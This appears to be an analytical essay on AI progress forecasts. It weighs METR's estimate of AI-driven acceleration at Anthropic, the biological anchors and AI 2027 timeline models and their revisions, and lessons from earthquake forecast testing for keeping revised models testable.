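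The index also has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch, unlike METR, does not tie its scores to anything outside the benchmarks. A 90% increase in points per year therefore depends on Epoch's statistical model, which determines how much ability a point represents at different levels. The accelerations that Epoch and METR report also do not independently confirm each other, since both come from largely the same AI systems.

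METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) claimed a further acceleration at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They compared the growth of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index since October 2025 with its earlier rate. The estimates come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), except for Anthropic's own figure, which comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

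| Estimate | Growth since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's systems | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased systems | 1.7 |
| Systems from all developers | 1.4 |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

The 95% interval excludes a multiple of 1, which would mean no acceleration. But the interval is only reliable if the analysis behind it is sound, and some alternative analyses lower the multiple to 1.1. The figure for all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

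METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio without any change in recent progress. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. METR thinks it could equally have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the assessment, adds that the METR team still disagreed about the evidence.

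In a record this short, a one-off jump can look like faster growth. If one system gains a year's worth of points at once and progress then continues as before, a line fitted to that year will be about twice as steep. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public systems alone could be read this way, as a jump at Claude Mythos with little change otherwise. He argues that the unreleased systems rule out this reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased systems, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. His argument depends on these systems, which nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test.

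METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. This could distinguish the two explanations, because growth driven by AI research should stay high or rise further as the systems improve, whereas growth after a jump would return to the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. It gives little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest system made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered with little thought and a company can speed up much less than its individual employees.

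Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this explanation. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Much of that material also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement instead of a record that rivals could score.

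So far the public trends show no clear second acceleration. METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months (about 110 days), longer than the 89 days it reported in January. Epoch's best score has also kept rising by close to 15 points a year. If Anthropic's unreleased systems are improving at the faster rate, public scores should reflect that once those systems are released. If the whole frontier began to grow 1.9 times as fast, Epoch's best score would reach about 195 by September 2027, compared with 182 at the present rate.

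## AI arrival-date models and their revisions, 2020 to 2026

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to replace human programmers, a forecaster estimates the level of ability it requires and works out when a capability trend will reach that level. Critics can check the trend every few months, but nobody can measure the required level until the milestone arrives. A revised date may therefore reflect new data, or just a new guess about the required level.

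### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a model called biological anchors. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation developers would need to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Cotra took her estimates, the "anchors", from biology. One was the computation a human brain performs on the way to adulthood. A far higher one was the computation performed by the whole of evolution.
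2. Forecast how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, given the price of computing, their budgets and the efficiency of their algorithms.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required one, and repeat this for many possible values to get a probability distribution.

If effective computation (raw computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

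years = log(computation required / computation available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose developers need ten billion times as much effective computation as they have now. If their supply triples every year, they will have enough in 21 years, and if it grows tenfold every year, they will have enough in 10. An error in the growth rate can therefore move the date by a decade, even if the anchor is right.

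In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, thinks even 2043 now looks late. He doesn't blame Cotra for leaving out self-improvement, which had barely begun to have effects when he wrote, and he thinks her anchors have held up well. The remaining possible source of error is the forecasts of what developers could afford, which John Crox checked in 2025 by comparing the inputs of Davidson's model with data that Epoch had collected for 2020 to 2025.

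One such input, the rate of algorithmic progress, soon proved wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 Epoch's researchers estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. Critics could find this error before 2053 because Cotra had stated each input separately, which let them compare each with the record.

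### The models behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its appendices contained models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One model extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level such a coder would need.

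That model allowed for exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, but it also gave a lot of weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next ones take 4.5, 4.05 and so on. These add up to

5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

After 50 months the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist and blogger titotal objected to this curve and to how strongly the forecast depended on it. The table shows how the choice of curve affects the time needed to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

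| Horizon today | Exponential, 5 months per doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

On the exponential curve, an AI system that could only do one-second tasks would be four years further from the goal than one that could do 15-minute tasks. On the superexponential curve, it would be only eight months further away. A forecast based on the superexponential curve therefore depends little on how capable AI is today, so measuring today's AI can do little to show that the forecast is wrong.

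titotal wanted either strong conceptual reasons for a model or a check against existing data before anyone based decisions on it, and found neither. He offered no model of his own, because he expected that it would be just as shaky and would only encourage overconfidence. He recommended plans that would still work if AI developed in unexpected ways. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters answered that they had never told anyone to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence too. One reader, in the comments on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, agreed that some hedging against unknowns was wise but thought a probabilistic model was still better than none.

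A critic can find faults in a model's mathematics before any outcome arrives, even without the rival forecast needed to bet against it. The project had shared a graph of how time horizons would grow, but titotal found that the model had not produced the curve on it, and the project had to correct the error.

The forecasters discounted their own model. It predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but the median forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the authors, was 2030 because he had added time for mistakes he did not know about. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. If he was right, this counts in favour of his judgement and against the model, so critics need to score the two separately.

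### A scenario year is not a median

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 before the AI 2027 scenario was published. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander, one of them, suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 to be the authors' median date for superintelligence.

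When the project published a new model in December 2025, the press compared its medians with the scenario's year. In Japan, 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the expected date had slipped about four years, from 2027 to 2031. But Kokotajlo's median had slipped less than two years, from 2028 for the intelligence explosion to late 2029 for full automation of coding. The change of milestone makes this delay look smaller than it was.

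A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time can reach AI sooner than its writer's own forecast. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, each lasting one year on average, with a chance of ending that stays constant over time. The most likely length of each stage is zero, because the chance that a stage is still running shrinks as time passes. But the most likely total is two years, and the median total is 2.7.

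### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. They expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario. They estimated an overall pace of about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff taken into account, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

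The overall figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The individual results also varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
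- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The speed-up that AI gave to software research was far behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for its beginning.

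Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own figures, the speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores, data-centre construction and other measures with little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, though it also depends on prices and marketing.

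The time horizons were graded twice because the graph was faulty. METR's measurements were growing at 66% of the pace of the graph's curve, but at 104% of the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model. Under the prequential rule that a forecast keeps its original score, the published graph gets 66%, because the graph is what readers saw. The 104% is evidence about the model, but it is weaker than a dated forecast because someone had to choose afterwards which of the model's many runs to grade.

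Critics also can't use a pace to judge how surprised the forecasters should be, because the scenario attaches no probability to its numbers. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland put the chance that AI systems adopt the goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any such specific prediction is likely to be wrong. Critics therefore need the project's probability forecasts to test it properly, and those have changed four times since the scenario appeared.

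### Four revisions in a year

A forecast arrival date can change because of new data, refitted parameters, a new model structure or a new milestone. The AI Futures Project usually changed several of these at once.

| Revision | New data | Parameters | Form of the model | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | Smaller speed-ups before full automation | New model | Automated Coder replaces superhuman coder |
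| April 2026 | METR's new task set and three new AI systems | Faster doubling, lower required horizon | | |
| August 2026 | Surveys of programmers, company revenue | Better research judgement in AI | Two new ways to date the Automated Coder, explicit training runs | |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Only values that match the report | Several simple models added | Focus moves to Superhuman AI Researcher |

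According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. A large part of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The December model also used a slightly easier milestone, which by itself should have brought the date forward. This milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

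In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists their reasons, so a reader can partly separate them. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

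To see how much each change matters, suppose the best system now has an 80% horizon of one hour, the horizon grows exponentially, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 working year | 60 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling alone brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement by another 6, though the project's model is more complicated than this calculation. The two changes rest on different kinds of evidence. Later measurements can show that a doubling time of 4 months was wrong, but testing today's systems cannot establish that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years instead of one.

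Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The same system's measured horizon had already helped raise the growth rate, so he may have counted some of the evidence twice. The lower requirement would be justified if the system was more useful in practice than its horizon suggested, but the April post does not separate the two effects.

People can also revise their forecasts without new evidence. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader gave his median dates, then moved them slightly later after thinking more carefully. He added that his views were not very stable when he reflected on them.

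### Programmers' speed-up as a yardstick

By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend was superexponential, which was one of titotal's complaints. The forecasters therefore added two other ways of estimating the milestone's date.

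One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company to a level that the forecasters guess would go with an Automated Coder. The other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1)]

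Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and an arrival date of May 2028. The table changes one number at a time, using other values mentioned in the August post.

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
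| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | About May 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

Changing the required level, which nobody can check, now moves the date by only four months. Most of the uncertainty is about the present uplift, which researchers can at least try to measure. The model also makes early predictions, such as an uplift of about 3.3 in February 2027 with Kokotajlo's values.

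But they will have trouble agreeing on whether it has reached 3.3. The 4 comes from employees' own estimates. The 1.04 is the bottom of the range in a METR study, which METR considers too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. As long as estimates of the present value range from 1.04 to 4, almost any result in February will be open to dispute.

After adding other evidence, the three forecasters published these ranges for the Automated Coder:

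| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's forecast is the easiest to refute. He gave a 10% chance that no Automated Coder would exist by April 2030, and Lifland gave almost 50%, so if none exists by then, a bet between them would pay Lifland about 5 to 1. That result would not undermine Lifland's own forecast, which would fail as badly only if there were still no Automated Coder in late 2070, an outcome to which he gave 10%.

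Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods (horizons, uplift and revenue) gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he and his colleagues chose the parameters by judgement and admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own parameter values for it.

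### The November miss

In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

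The December model had moved the dates later largely by assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do everything. METR's estimate, if right, suggests that the forecasters set this early speed-up too low. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up factor of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although three months earlier they had put reality at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The two comparisons use different measures, since the earlier one combined many quantities.

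A rival who had given the same event a 50% chance would have multiplied her money by at least 0.5/0.04, or 12.5, in a single bet at the August forecast's odds. This is less than the factor of 20 needed to reject a forecaster at the 5% level, and there are reasons to lower it.

The forecasters picked the 1.7 threshold after METR had published, so nobody had bet on it in August. Any high result looks improbable if the threshold is set exactly there. A critic who wants a fair bet without a threshold can agree beforehand on a payout of 1/(2√p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average payout is exactly 1. At a p of 4%, this bet pays 2.5, a fifth as much as the bet on a fixed threshold.

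Nobody has observed a speed-up of 1.7 either. It is an estimate built on METR's estimate, for which METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale turns METR's factor of 2 into 2^0.8, or 1.7, but it turns 1.3 into only 1.2. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as probable if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. Even with the threshold fixed in advance, the rival's advantage would then be

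(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)/(0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1) = 5.5/1.36 ≈ 4

The miss is therefore moderate evidence against the August version, but far from a refutation. It is also only one event at one company. Lifland and Halstead had given the speed-up an even lower chance, but their misses add little evidence because all three forecasters used the same model.

Because Anthropic cut material from METR's report, outsiders have little to check the estimate against. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but she agreed that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

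### Keeping the runs that match

The AI Futures Model draws random values for its uncertain parameters, simulates the course of events, and repeats this many times. To correct the model in November, the forecasters kept its form and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

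Filtering runs this way is a legitimate refit. It is Bayesian updating by simulation, and it doesn't erase the August forecast's bad score. But because the outcome had a forecast probability below 4%, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs remain. These come from the extreme edge of the original distribution, where the forecasters had little reason to get the details right.

The filter also takes for granted that the model has the right form. Suppose that in August a forecaster was 90% sure of the form, and that the model gave the speed-up a 4% chance. She gave the other 10% to some different model, under which the speed-up had a 40% chance. After the miss,

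P(different model) = (0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.040/0.076 ≈ 53%

She should now think it slightly more likely than not that her model has the wrong form, yet the filtered runs all come from that model. The result also depends heavily on the choice of filter. When the forecasters added a second filter, requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining runs were speeding up less steeply.

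Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler calculations. "Research taste" in the table means skill at judging which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
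| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up employees report | Mid-2028 |

All three August forecasters and their co-authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The methods agree fairly well, but most extrapolate the same recent acceleration, and several use Anthropic's own data. If METR has overstated that acceleration, many of these dates will be too early.

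The forecasters also looked for the cause of the error in the model's parameters and structure. They called this work highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They did find that, if METR's estimate is right, recent points on Epoch's index must each have brought a larger increase in speed-up than earlier points did. The August model would then have been wrong about how capability speeds up research, even if it had forecast capability correctly.

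### Replies since 10 November

Some critics thought the forecasters should have revised their forecasts sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. Mowshowitz later argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November revisions merely corrected an earlier failure to update. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

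The August forecasters could not have used an estimate that Anthropic published in September. But critics can check the charge against the record with a version of Nordhaus's test of whether past revisions predict later ones.

Naam also compared his OpenAI data with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that the length of real research tasks had grown far more slowly than the scenario predicted. His objection is strongest against the April version, which depended on METR's time horizons. The August version gave most weight to programmers' speed-up, which is closer to real work, and the November version started from the pace of progress inside Anthropic. But METR measured that pace on an index of benchmark scores, so part of his objection still applies to the November version.

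The disagreement between Zvi and the project will be hard to settle. Suppose he gives a 40% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, and the project gives 60%. Whether or not one arrives, the winner of a bet between them would gain only a factor of 1.5. Naam's claim is easier to test because OpenAI can measure the length of completed tasks every few months.

### What two series of medians can establish

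Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough forecasts for critics to follow how each changed his mind. The table gives their median forecasts, with the milestone in brackets.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2027 (intelligence explosion) | |
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early 2032 (Automated Coder) |
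| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | About 2030 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |

In both series, the forecast date moved later and then earlier, so the complaint that these forecasters only ever postpone it is wrong. Kokotajlo is back at 2027, where he started, so comparing only his first and last forecasts would wrongly suggest that he had hardly changed his mind.

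The revisions give a little support to Zvi's suspicion. Kokotajlo moved his date later twice and then earlier three times, so three of the four revisions after his first went in the same direction as the one before. If the directions were independent coin tosses, at least three of the four would match 31% of the time. Lifland moved his date later once and then earlier three times, so two of the three revisions after his first repeated the previous direction. At least two of the three would match half the time by chance. Lifland's revisions are hardly separate evidence, because the two men work together and respond to the same news.

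Critics also can't tell from the medians whether the swings were too large. The milestones change from row to row, a median can drift even when the forecaster updates correctly, and modest evidence can move the median of a very wide distribution a long way. Lifland's August range for the Automated Coder, for example, ran from 2027 to 2070. The belief-movement test needs the probability assigned to one fixed event at each forecast date, such as "an Automated Coder by the end of 2028". The project publishes full distributions, so a critic could extract these probabilities for every version since January 2026. But with one event and three revisions, only extreme swings would count as evidence of irrationality.

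## Rules that keep a revised model testable

The AI Futures Project publishes its model, its parameters and its reasons for changing them, which is more than most forecasters do. But its members still decide when to revise the model, which milestone to forecast and how to grade the result. Seismologists had the same problem for decades and solved it by having someone else run the models.

### The earthquake testing centres

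The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began work in California in 2007, runs forecasting models that other scientists submit. By 2016 it was evaluating 442 models, with forecasts covering periods from 30 minutes to five years, according to Liukis, Werner and colleagues (2016), in *Recent Achievements of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, and Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe the procedure:

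1. Before an experiment starts, the participants agree on the region, the range of magnitudes, the input data, the source of the outcomes and the tests. Each forecast must have "zero degrees of freedom", so that nobody can interpret it afterwards.
2. A research group hands over its computer code. Staff at the testing centre install the code on a development machine and check that it reproduces the group's own forecasts.
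3. They run it on a second machine for weeks or months to make sure that it works without help.
4. A third machine then produces the real forecasts. For a next-day model, it starts at midnight and uses only the earthquakes recorded up to then.
5. The testers compare the stored forecasts with an official earthquake catalogue.

Each next-day forecast for California divides the state and its surroundings into 7,682 map squares and 51 ranges of magnitude. It gives an expected number of earthquakes for each of the 391,782 combinations.

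The code that a group submits contains its updating rule. Most of the California models took in new earthquakes every night but kept their parameters fixed for years. One family, STEP, also re-estimated the parameters of each aftershock sequence as it developed. Its developers could not intervene, so CSEP tested the re-estimation along with the rest of the model. The same procedure would work for a model that refitted every parameter every night.

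The results for California appeared in August 2026. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 51,625 next-day forecasts that 27 models issued between 2007 and 2018. The main analysis covers 21 models and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

| What the test compared | Models that passed, out of 21 |
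|---|---|
| Total number of earthquakes, Poisson distribution | 2 |
| Total number of earthquakes, negative binomial distribution | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes, stricter of two tests | 20 |

The first two rows use the same forecasts and the same earthquakes. A Poisson distribution assumes that earthquakes occur independently, so the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its mean. The original STEP model expected 398 earthquakes during its years of service, which gives a 95% Poisson range of about 359 to 437. Only 332 occurred, so the model failed. But earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, which makes the counts vary much more than a Poisson distribution allows. The negative binomial distribution allows for the extra variation, and the testers used the historical record to estimate how large that variation is.

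The wider ranges are justified because seismologists knew about clustering long before the experiment, but the choice of distribution changed the verdict on 18 of the 21 models. The models supplied only average rates, so the testers had to add the spread themselves. The forecasts therefore did not quite have zero degrees of freedom.

CSEP also compared the models with a fixed map of average earthquake rates. From January 2013 to July 2016, the best model beat this map by an average of 4.16 units of log score for each square where an earthquake occurred, which means it gave the observed pattern a probability about 64 times as high per square. Between July and October 2012, when a swarm of earthquakes struck southern California, even the leading models had no significant advantage over the map.

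### The Parkfield forecast

A famous earlier forecast had few of these safeguards. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh's *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* said the next was expected before 1993. According to CISN, California's seismic network, their 1985 forecast gave a window of five years either side of 1988. A national council of experts endorsed the forecast and the US Geological Survey notified the state, but the earthquake did not come until September 2004.

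The narrow window depended on leaving out the 1934 earthquake. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) points out that the forecasters omitted it because it did not fit the regular pattern of the others. A reader can easily reproduce the effect by numbering the earthquakes from 1 to 6, fitting a straight line to their dates and extending it to number 7.

| Earthquakes used | Central forecast | 95% range |
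|---|---|---|
| All except 1934 | 1988 | 1983 to 1993 |
| All six | 1983 | 1967 to 2000 |

Leaving out the 1934 earthquake cut the width of the range by more than two thirds. The 2004 earthquake came too late for either version, but a forecast from all six earthquakes would have been much less impressive. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* adds that everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not yet happened. A range that took this into account would have ended in October 1991.

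After the 2004 earthquake, people disagreed about how much of the forecast had failed. CISN writes that the forecast's "temporal element" clearly failed, which leaves room to credit it for the place and the size. Jackson and Kagan (2006) reject this in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*. They argue that the earthquake also differed in character from the predicted one, that people could have expected a similar earthquake from a simple model of chance, and that the prediction had been too vague in several respects.

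The theory behind the forecast holds that a given stretch of fault tends to break repeatedly in similar, "characteristic" earthquakes. Jackson and Kagan say the original version has failed comprehensive tests. Official hazard calculations used looser versions, which let neighbouring stretches of fault affect each other and treat the parameters as uncertain. These changes may well be realistic, but they add adjustable parameters, and Jackson and Kagan complain that this makes the theory "harder to falsify".

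The Parkfield experiment was meant to record the final stages before an earthquake, but its instruments detected no obvious warning signs. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

### Closing the escapes

Critics can ask any forecaster who revises a model to follow six rules, each of which closes a particular escape.

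**A forecaster should keep a dated archive of every version.** Without one, she can claim that her model had always implied what happened. The archive should include the code, parameters and data, because a headline date is not enough to reconstruct the forecast. Even in CSEP's archive, Serafini and colleagues found four models with two different forecasts stored under the same date. They compared these with the neighbouring days and, if that did not settle the matter, kept the one generated last. One doubtful version would matter much more to a project that issues four a year than five doubtful days do among 51,625 forecasts.

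An archive also provides a benchmark for later models. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) found that a newer model did better than the archived ones in most periods, though not during swarms. The newer model's results come from a hindcast, so they are weaker evidence about that model than the archived forecasts are about the older ones.

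**Old versions should keep running beside new ones.** Otherwise a forecaster can credit her revision with an improvement that came from an easier period. CSEP ran two versions of one model that differed only in how widely they spread the influence of past earthquakes across the map. From 2013 to 2016, the version with less spreading did significantly better. Both versions were tested on the same earthquakes, so an easier period cannot explain the difference. The AI Futures Project could do the same by feeding new data to its August 2026 model while publishing forecasts from the November one.

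**A forecast should fix its definitions and data source.** This prevents arguments, like those over Parkfield, about whether the event that occurred was the one forecast. AI forecasters find this rule difficult because their tests stop being useful over time. When METR changes its tasks, a forecaster can limit the problem by asking for several AI systems to be measured on both the old and new sets, and by stating in advance how she will convert results between them.

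**Score near-term quantities while the final event is distant.** Otherwise, a forecast of a remote event can go untested for decades. Some earthquake hazard models cover 50 years, and Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest testing the models' components separately or reformulating the models to predict something observable sooner. In the AI Futures Model, the near-term quantity is the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers. But predicting such quantities correctly supports the distant forecast only if people who disagree about the distant event also expect different values for them.

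**Forecasters and their critics should name the rejection threshold and the rival model in advance.** The AI Futures Project's November miss would have been stronger evidence if somebody had set the threshold beforehand. The CSEP count tests show that a threshold must come with a probability distribution, because "reject outside the 95% range" is incomplete if nobody has said how to calculate the range.

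**Forecasters should record every change and the reason for it.** Otherwise, they may count the same evidence twice, or add a parameter after each miss until the model can fit any result. CSEP prefers to run models itself, partly because a model run elsewhere can change during testing. For forecasts it cannot run, such as those of government agencies, Schorlemmer and colleagues want a log of model changes. A useful entry would also state what result would make the forecaster reverse the change.

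### Frozen questions about AI in 2025

A survey can apply some of these rules without access to anyone's model. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most questions named a measure and an end date, and some participants gave 80% ranges. Participants could not change their answers after the survey closed. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

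| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
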